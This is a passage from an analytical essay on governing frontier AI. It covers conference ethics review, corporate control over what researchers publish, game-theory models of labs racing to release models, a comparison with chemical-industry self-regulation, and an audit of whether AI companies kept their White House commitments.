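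More worryingly, committees often disagreed about which papers to flag. In a separate experiment, NeurIPS had sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. Committees flagging at random would have agreed on fewer than one paper on average, so the reviewers were noticing something real. Specialist ethics reviewers also disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue in about a quarter of the papers that two of them assessed. Late in the process, the chairs resorted to keyword searches and found papers that nobody had flagged, including some on generating faces and voices.

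A flag might still be useful if it led researchers to change their work. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, using reviews published by ICLR, another large conference. They found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they mainly changed how they wrote about it. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had changes to the methods or procedures in question, such as removing names from data or adding a safety test.

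Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. The next conference's reviewers would not normally know about the earlier flag. The study leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect of flagging. But some of the 76 changes may have had nothing to do with the flag.

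After a similar exercise in 2021, the chairs of NAACL, a conference on language technology, concluded that a programme committee was not the best group to enforce ethical standards. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* recommends doing as much of the review as possible before authors submit their papers.

### Reviewing research before it starts

Many researchers supported earlier review. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from NeurIPS and another leading conference, ICML, in September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 59% of the 524 respondents agreed that institutions should review work before publication if it had some chance of doing harm. Only 22% thought that researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought they must always share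 a general description of their methods.

These figures suggest that the norm against withholding a model was weaker than GPT-2's critics implied. But only 17% of the researchers contacted took part, and the question described review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing. Respondents could favour such a discussion without wanting anyone to have a veto.

Stanford University tried a stronger version, the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues designed and ran. Researchers could receive a grant from a large AI institute at the university only after completing the review. Applicants had to describe their project's risks to society and say what they would do about them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal that the institute wanted to fund. The reviewers could ask for changes and, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the institute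 made the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for further work on all six large grants and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. Of the researchers on small grants who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These answers are self-reported, and some of the researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

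One team planned to develop a sensor for detecting stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might use it to watch their staff, but at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel pressed for details, they committed to explaining the privacy protections, and why these mattered, in every paper from the project. The review changed the project early enough to influence the sensor's design, but a company that later built its own would not have to keep the researchers' promise.

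A company also doesn't need a university grant to train a frontier model. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could require a similar review before granting something their own researchers compete for, such as permission to hire. The company would then control both the review and the resource.

### When the employer reviews the paper

A dispute at Google in late 2020 showed how a company could control what its researchers published. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from the web and produce fluent text that readers mistake for understanding. Google told Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked for an explanation and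 set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that the paper did not meet the company's standard for publication. He said that it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given Google's reviewers a day's notice instead of the usual two weeks. The paper passed peer review at an academic conference and came out in March 2021, without the names of some of its Google authors. Google's clearance process failed to stop it largely because some of the authors worked elsewhere. Neither review gave anyone authority over the language models that Google was building.

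By 2025 the restrictions reportedly covered much more than criticism. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a *Financial Times* report in which seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now publishing the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's language models. DeepMind replied that the rules spared researchers wasted effort by telling them early what they could publish, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

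A company could defend some, but not all, of this on safety as well as commercial grounds, since a paper on a better training method also helps less careful developers. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that DeepMind had also held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the clearance process kept back results that outsiders needed to judge the models on sale.

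Employment contracts can restrict what researchers say outside their papers. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in November 2026 that staff at DeepMind in London were objecting to agreements not to disparage the company. Dozens had joined an internal discussion about them. It was unclear whether Google would enforce the agreements, or legally could, but one employee thought they were meant to intimidate people. The article draws on a *Washington Post* investigation and includes no reply from Google.

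Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish. The companies said they were concerned that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

### Galactica and criticism after release

Academics have sometimes had more influence as members of the public than as reviewers, as with Meta's Galactica, whose public demo lasted three days in November 2022. Meta had trained the model on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and the demo could summarise research or write an encyclopaedia article. Scientists tried it on subjects they knew, and Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found its answers wrong or biased but authoritative in tone. Others got it to write plausible articles on absurd subjects, such as the history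 of bears in space.

Meta withdrew the demo faster than any conference could have reviewed a paper about it. The critics had no formal power, but they had expertise, a public audience and direct access to the model. Meta also had a reputation to protect among scientists, who were the product's intended users.

The critics' success was limited. Meta left the weights available for download and kept its paper online. The episode also did not establish a norm against releasing chatbots that make things up. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had the same fault, about two weeks later and kept it running. Public criticism works when a company has more to lose from embarrassment than from withdrawing the product, and a chatbot with millions of users is much harder to withdraw than a three-day-old demo.

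### From papers to system cards

A conference can influence a company only if the company wants something from it, such as recognition, recruits or other scientists' trust. In 2020 OpenAI still described its leading model in a conference paper. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it instead published its own technical report and a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards, so conference reviewers had no submission to examine. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, design or training data, citing competition and safety.

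Companies kept publishing academic papers. In the 2020 data that Ashurst and colleagues collected, 38% of accepted NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and DeepMind continued to publish hundreds of papers a year. But these papers don't have to be about the models that companies sell. Once companies had customers, they could announce a model to everyone who mattered commercially in a blog post, on a date they chose, whereas a conference takes months to decide whether to accept a paper.

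Universities also lost people who could have reviewed the companies' work. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the companies are drawing away professors and students whose expertise society needs to govern AI. Submissions to NeurIPS more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, to over 21,000. Even if companies had submitted every system card to the conference, its organizers would have struggled to find enough independent experts to read them closely.

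### A proposal to demand evidence

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, four Oxford computer scientists proposed a way for conferences to regain some influence (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the most consequential claims are often the hardest to check. Image-recognition papers normally come with code and a fixed set of test pictures, but a developer that says outside testers found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons may publish neither the test nor the level it counts as dangerous.

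The proposed rules would apply when a paper argues that a highly capable model is safe enough or that its safeguards are adequate, but not when it only reports a test score. Authors would list each safety claim, state the exact model version and test conditions, and choose one of three disclosure levels for the evidence.

| Level | Who sees the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
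| Public | Everyone, in enough detail to repeat the test | A full scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside; the authors explain why | Background only, not a case for release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the levels with an invented model. Its developer reports that extra training raised the share of harmful requests the model refused from 71% to 94% on a public test, which anyone can repeat. The developer also says the model stayed below a dangerous level on 2,400 private prompts about weapons, and shows these prompts only to the panel because publishing them could help an attacker. It says 90 days of monitoring found no increase in incidents, but will not share the records even in confidence. The developer's paper may include this claim as context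 but not use it to justify releasing the model.

In the scheme's first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist. In the second, it would try out a confidential panel of five to seven people on no more than five papers. In the third, it would label accepted papers by level of disclosure and could reject authors who had claimed in bad faith that they needed secrecy.

The controlled level does not require publication, which answers the objection that publishing dangerous tests would itself be dangerous. Medical ethics boards already review confidential records. A laboratory test may still not predict how a model behaves in use. Stating the test's conditions does not solve this problem, but it does stop authors from claiming more than they measured.

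It is harder to find a panel that is both expert and independent. Vishwarupe and colleagues would admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, and would exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. These limits are a sensible protection against bias, but they shrink an already small pool of experts. The record of ethics review also suggests that ordinary reviewers would often disagree about which papers contained a safety claim.

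The most serious objection is that companies do not need NeurIPS. A developer that finds the rules burdensome can move its safety claim from the paper to a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies still want the legitimacy of peer review, and that regulators give more weight to peer-reviewed findings. This may be true of research on training methods, which companies still submit. It is less convincing for decisions to release particular models, since OpenAI released GPT-4 without a conference paper and customers bought it anyway. The proposal would probably improve the safety claims that companies choose to submit, but NeurIPS cannot make them submit the rest.

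## How commercial self-interest favoured both caution and speed

AI companies could do without conferences, but they still needed customers, investors and staff. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* argues that commercial incentives are likely to shape how AI develops and spreads, because private firms lead the field. Companies sometimes held a model back because releasing it looked bad for business, and outsiders could mistake this commercial caution for principle.

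### Six motives

| Motive | Reason to hold back | Reason to release |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Bad answers embarrass a trusted brand | Without a product, the company looks behind |
| Liability | Victims may sue | None |
| Secrecy | Published weights and methods help rivals | None, though selling hosted access keeps the weights secret |
| Revenue | Large models are expensive to run | Customers pay for access |
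| Being first | None | An early lead may win lasting customers |
| Convictions | A release may speed up a dangerous race | Real use teaches a developer about safety |

Secrecy affects how a company releases a model more than when it does so. A company that wants to hide its methods can still sell hosted access to the model as soon as it is ready.

Companies' convictions predict their release decisions less well than their other motives do. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they were worried about powerful AI, but they handled release differently. OpenAI argued in 2020 that putting models into customers' hands would teach it how to deploy later ones safely. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, at first held back its chatbot Claude, partly to avoid adding to the hype about AI.

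### Two labs deciding whether to release

Suppose two labs, A and B, have equally capable new models, and each must release its model or wait. Before counting any harm, they earn these profits, with A's first:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A releases** | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

Each release also has a 5% chance of doing harm worth 200, so the expected harm is 10. The lab that released the model bears a share *s* of this harm through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business, and other people bear the rest. A release therefore costs the lab 10*s* on average.

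If B waits, A earns 10 by waiting and 14 − 10*s* by releasing, so it releases when *s* is below 40%. If B releases, A earns 4 by waiting and 7 − 10*s* by releasing, so it releases when *s* is below 30%. B faces the same choice.

When *s* is below 30%, each lab releases whatever it expects the other to do. At 10%, each earns 6, but would earn 10 if both waited, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the labs bore none of the harm, they would benefit from an enforceable agreement to wait, because each would earn 10 instead of the 7 it would earn if both released. When *s* is above 40%, each lab does best by waiting, whatever its rival does.

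Between 30% and 40%, each lab wants to do the opposite of its rival. At 35%, releasing alone earns 10.5, slightly more than the 10 from waiting together. Joining a rival's release earns 3.5, slightly less than the 4 from staying out. In the stable outcome, one lab releases and the other waits, but each would rather be the one that releases. If they choose at the same moment and neither has a reason to give way, each releases with probability one half, so both release a quarter of the time.

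Courts can raise *s* only until the damages equal what the lab is worth. A lab worth 50 can lose at most 50 of the 200, so its share cannot exceed 25%, and it will release even if the law makes it fully responsible. An insurer that charged in advance for the whole risk would restore the incentive to wait. But *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe.

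Some proposals would deliberately lower *s*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests that developers could volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. In return, nobody could sue them for damages when customers misused their models. Companies dislike liability, so this could persuade them to volunteer, but it would also remove a reason for caution. The arrangement would reduce harm only if the oversight prevented more harm than the fear of lawsuits had.

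The example leaves out the people who go without the models' benefits while the labs wait. It also assumes that waiting does not make a model safer and that the labs know the odds of harm, which real labs can only guess.

The labs in the example also choose only once. If they expect to face the same choice again, a lab with *s* at 10% gains 3 by releasing alone today (13 instead of 10) but loses 4 in each later round in which both release (6 instead of 10). Waiting is then the better choice if each lab can see what the other did and the chance of another round is at least three in seven, or about 43%. Companies can easily check each other's public releases, but not what they do with models internally.

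### What published race models add

In the example, each lab bears only the losses caused by its own model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead models a disaster that would hit every player, whoever caused it. That loss is part of each player's payoff whether the player waits or deploys, so it cancels out of the decision, whatever its size.

The two-lab example can show the same effect. Suppose there is a single 5% chance of disaster if either lab or both release, and both labs bear the share *s* of the harm. If B releases, A faces the same risk either way and earns 3 more by releasing too, even if *s* is 100%. If B waits, A prefers to wait when *s* is above 40%. Above that level, the labs may therefore both wait or both release, depending on what each expects of the other, and a lab that fears a catastrophe may still release if it is convinced that its rival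 will.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs do research rather than when they release. Three labs compete for a commercial prize from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its research adds, much like a lab with *s* at 33%. A common rule would set one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff.

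| Case in Gan's model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace | 57% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 6% |

In the model, racing labs get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring. This supports the companies' complaint that acting alone achieves little, although it still reduces risk in the model.

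These figures do not measure real companies. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race as fast as the scenario assumed. With a starting risk of 25%, the prize explains on average less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule. The labs' failure to count the full danger explains the rest.

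Racing also brings less advantage when technology is unpredictable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival countries, one of which can race while the other pauses. By its formula, if the countries start level and uncertainty is low (0.15 on the model's scale), the racing country wins about 73% of the time. With ten times as much uncertainty, it wins about 52% of the time. A player who knows this may find a pause attractive out of self-interest alone.

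People do not always race for the reasons these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Under the rules set out in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe development always earned more in the current round but raised a player's risk of losing everything at the end. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Appetite for risk did not fully explain participants' unsafe choices, which also depended on their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and a fear of falling behind. A participant in a game has much less at stake than a company's board, but the result suggests that a rival's launch can change a company's behaviour even if its view of the danger stays the same.

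Real labs can also release a model to some users first, instead of withholding it or releasing it to everyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) analyses a lab that sets the capability of the models available to attackers and to defenders. Giving both sides the same model helps defenders little, because their protection comes from having a more capable model than the attackers. In this analysis, the lab's best choice is to give defenders early access. Language models supplied the capability estimates, and the lab has no competitor that might release first, so the result is weak evidence of how long early access could last.

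### GPT-3, where control also earned money

In 2019 OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for its computing, but "would mean changing our focus", as quoted by TechTalks. On 11 June 2020 it launched a product, an API that gave approved customers access to GPT-3 and related models. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted the launch with the company's decision to withhold GPT-2.

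OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research and safety work, the largest models were too expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the models. Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking how risky it was, who would use it and how freely it could generate text.

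Vanian (2020) reports in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said OpenAI needed a for-profit arm to pay its enormous computing bills. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

OpenAI's reasons all favoured the same decision, so the decision alone does not show which mattered most. The review of applications is better evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously, because it could lose the company paying customers. The commercial motive is clearer from the licence OpenAI granted Microsoft in September 2020 to use GPT-3 in Microsoft's own products, which brought in business without giving OpenAI any more control. Researchers had less success than customers. Tens of thousands applied for academic access, and OpenAI initially accepted very few.

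### Google, ChatGPT and Bing

Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but let outsiders use it only in limited trials. OpenAI released ChatGPT free to the public on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". Soon afterwards, Google staff asked their managers whether the company was losing its lead. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the company faced more "reputational risk" from wrong information and so moved "more conservatively than a small startup", CNBC reported. Gizmodo reported that Google did not plan to rush its models out.

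Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, gave a less flattering account three years later. He said, in remarks quoted in Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots "say dumb things", and that it had invested too little and not taken the technology seriously enough. Brin was explaining in hindsight how a rival got ahead, but if he was right, some of Google's apparent caution came from underestimating how much people would want a chatbot.

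Dean and Brin were worried mainly about damage to Google, whose search engine depended on people trusting its answers, rather than about danger to the public. A start-up had less trust to lose. In the two-lab example, Google's *s* might have been 45% and OpenAI's 10%. OpenAI would then release regardless of what Google did, and Google would wait, because waiting would earn it 4 and releasing only 2.5.

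Google did not wait long. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a company-wide "code red" over the threat to its search business, according to EncycloReader, and called in Brin and his co-founder, Larry Page, for emergency meetings. CNBC saw internal documents showing that Google was testing a search page that could answer questions in conversation. The example can explain Google's change of course even if the risk stayed the same. If ChatGPT's popularity meant a company without a chatbot would earn 1 instead of 4, Google would now do better by releasing.

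Microsoft had more to gain than Google from disrupting search, because its search engine, Bing, had few users. In February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used ChatGPT's technology, and Google presented its chatbot Bard. Bard's first demonstration went badly, and Mollman (2023) reported that Google staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans.

The companies kept some safeguards despite the rush. In early March, Fortune (2023) noted that both chatbots were still open only to testers, who were already publishing strange conversations with Bing. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer who had worked with LaMDA, thought that Bing's chatbot "seems more unstable as a persona", though he had not used it himself. Limited access helped the companies find such faults early. It also let them announce a product before it was ready for everyone, which suited companies that did not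 want to appear to be falling behind.

### When restraint is evidence of sincerity

Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a CSET paper, gives this delay as an example of a costly signal. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was then on OpenAI's board, and Altman objected to how it compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

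A costly signal shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not find it worth the price. CSET defines the term more broadly, as a statement or action for which the sender will pay if it fails to keep its word. It describes four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example by building a testing facility.
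- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that falls due in the future, such as continuing checks on AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

CSET classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue it might have earned. CSET thought OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 was a less effective signal, because the earlier rush around ChatGPT had overshadowed it.

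In the two-lab example, if *s* is 10% and the rival waits, a lab that also waits gives up 3. A lab that cared only about profit would do so only if it expected its caution to bring in at least 3 in trust and future business. If *s* is 45% instead, waiting earns 0.5 more than releasing, so even that lab would wait. Google's caution with LaMDA looks more like the second case, so it reveals little about Google's concern for the public.

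A delayed release is weaker evidence that a company is sincere if insincere companies often delay too. Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 50% chance of being sincere, and that sincere companies delay 80% of the time. A delay should raise the observer's estimate to 89% if insincere companies delay 10% of the time, but only to 67% if they delay 40% of the time.

Claude's delay falls in between. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew how much a chatbot would be worth, so Anthropic may not have expected to lose much by waiting. Waiting became more expensive once ChatGPT showed how popular a chatbot could be, but Anthropic was a small company and may not have been ready to serve the public anyway. The delay also did little to slow the race, because OpenAI, Microsoft and Google went ahead.

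The meaning of a signal can also change once people reward it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how easily signals can be faked and how perverse incentives change their meaning over time. In 2026 Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon over military use of its models won it admirers and briefly took Claude to the top of the US App Store, as Axios reported. This does not show that Anthropic took its position for publicity, because the strength of the signal depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision. But its competitors have now seen that restraint can attract customers, so a similar refusal in future would be weaker evidence of principle.

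### The incentives in late 2026

By 2026 a delay could cost far more than it had in 2022. On 26 October Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives that total for the first half of the year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) puts revenue for the same months of 2025 at $1.16 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 averaged about $2.7 billion a month. If withholding a new model reduced that by a tenth, each month of delay would cost about $270 million.

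The filing also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion, which overstates Anthropic's need for money. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explains that about $72.4 billion of the loss was a non-cash accounting charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months and had $131 billion available.

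Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure on it to keep releasing models. Tully (2026) puts them at $441 billion in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, while Mowshowitz estimates about $800 billion for computing. Either sum is several times the cash Anthropic holds, so the company needs to keep increasing its revenue by offering models that customers prefer to its rivals'.

Competitors face similar pressure from investors. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, listed its shares in June 2026 and that observers expect OpenAI to follow in 2027. A company preparing to sell shares has reason to show rapid growth, and a serious accident could ruin the sale. The stock market may therefore encourage companies to avoid visible accidents without making them slow down.

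Anthropic's seven founders will keep 50.1% of the votes after the listing, so outside shareholders could not force them to release a model. The founders could act on their convictions at the shareholders' expense, but nothing obliges them to choose caution. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not get AI to improve AI. A lab in Gan's model would behave the same way, because slowing down alone brings only part of the benefit and gives rivals a better chance at the prize.

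### What happened in the chemical industry

If one company's restraint achieves little, companies could agree on shared rules. American chemical companies tried this in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People blamed the whole industry rather than particular companies, so each company had a stake in how the others behaved.

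The Chemical Manufacturers Association made all its members accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing their waste but did not specify by how much. Members graded their own progress, and nobody had to check the grades. The association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other chemical companies. They used legally required emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

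Companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were larger, better known or more polluting than their peers. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that had nothing to do with the programme.

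Two problems could explain the result. Poor performers may join a programme to look respectable (adverse selection), and members may stop trying once they have joined (a form of moral hazard). *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation while others do the work.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear power companies' own programme, which another scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme had fewer members, who competed less with one another, and a government regulator could punish those who ignored the rules. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both investigate companies and penalise them. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of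 Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. He said the research had by then helped to improve Responsible Care.

As in the chemical industry, one frontier AI company's accident can damage the reputation of all, and companies have set their own targets and reported on themselves. But frontier AI, like nuclear power, has only a few companies, so each can watch the others more easily and has more to lose if the whole industry is discredited. They also compete much harder than the nuclear companies did, so each has more to gain by skimping on safety.

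The comparison is therefore a reason not to treat signing a voluntary code as evidence that a company behaves better than one that did not sign. It cannot show that AI companies broke their promises, and testing that would be harder than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could count the pounds of toxic chemicals listed in a public register for each plant and year, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how much risk an AI company creates.

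## Voluntary commitments and how far they were kept

Outsiders can compare what an AI company promised governments with what it later published, though they cannot measure how much risk the company creates. Researchers and campaigners have made this comparison mainly for the eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

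### The parts of a promise

Outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if it specifies who is promising, what they will do, by when, who will check, and what happens if they break it. Neither set of promises specifies the last two.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Seven companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 |
| What | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | A published safety framework, and eight commitments on managing severe risks |
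| By when | No dates; in effect until regulations cover the same issues | Framework due by the AI summit in France in February 2025 |
| Who checks | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| What follows a breach | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. The companies agreed to test models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on new models, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

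Some of these promises are almost too vague to break. For example, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean giving such a team a veto over releases or hiring one more person. Others are fairly precise. The companies promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety tests they had run and the model's significant limitations, and anyone can check whether such a report exists.

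The words "within scope" left a loophole in this promise. For the first seven signatories, the promise covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, so a company whose new model was the second best in the world could publish nothing and still keep its word. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House instead compared each of their new models with the company's own best one, which covered many more releases.

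The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, similarly mixes specific and vague promises. Companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the French summit, which is easy to check. They also promised to "continually invest in advancing their ability" to manage risks, without saying how much. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. They could also change their approach if they publicly explained why.

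### An audit of the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point only if documents it had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

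OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). The other ten scored 53% or less, and Apple came last with 13%. The reported average is 54% in the published paper's abstract, 53.3% in its results section, 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website, and 53% in the preprint's abstract.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, where the average was 34%.

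| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-teams for every risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
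| Supports efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The indicators that every company met took little effort. One was describing what a model can do, which also serves as advertising. Another was belonging to a forum, and all 16 companies got that point because they had joined the same US government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

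The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes advice on safety practices. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped, but its members also included the largest developers of frontier models, which had more staff to write documents and more reason to expect scrutiny.

### Evidence of disclosure, not of conduct

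A zero in the audit means the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept the promise. The company may still have done the work, since only the promise on public reporting required it to publish anything. A zero is least informative about the security of model weights, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for security, so other companies could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

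The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that made no audio or image models got all four points for labelling AI-generated content because they had nothing to label. Apple, which did make such models, got none of those points, and its score for the entire audit was four.

The commitments' vague wording also left room for judgement in scoring. Two researchers each scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, then settled the rest with their colleagues. If both had awarded points at random at about the same overall rate, they would have agreed about half the time. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

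Later signatories had less time to act before the audit's cut-off. This matters for Apple, which signed in July 2024 and had about five months. The difference in time explains much less of the gap between the companies that signed in July 2023, which averaged 69%, and those that signed only two months later, in September, which averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the commitments suited the July 2023 group's business better. Some signatories largely did not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them.

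A high score does not prove good conduct either, because checking whether a company does red-teaming does not measure how carefully it does so. OpenAI earned points for red-teaming, but in July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a whistleblower who had told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

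Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded people for reporting flaws, but their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise to reward reports of flaws was so loosely worded that even a programme with many such exclusions arguably complied.

The audit also can't show how much the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues did not score companies that never signed, so they had no comparison group like the one King and Lenox used for the chemical industry. The signatories might have tested their models and published reports without the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months listing what they did for each promise, so that readers can see what is new. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its actions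 to its promises, though the page still relies on the company's own account.

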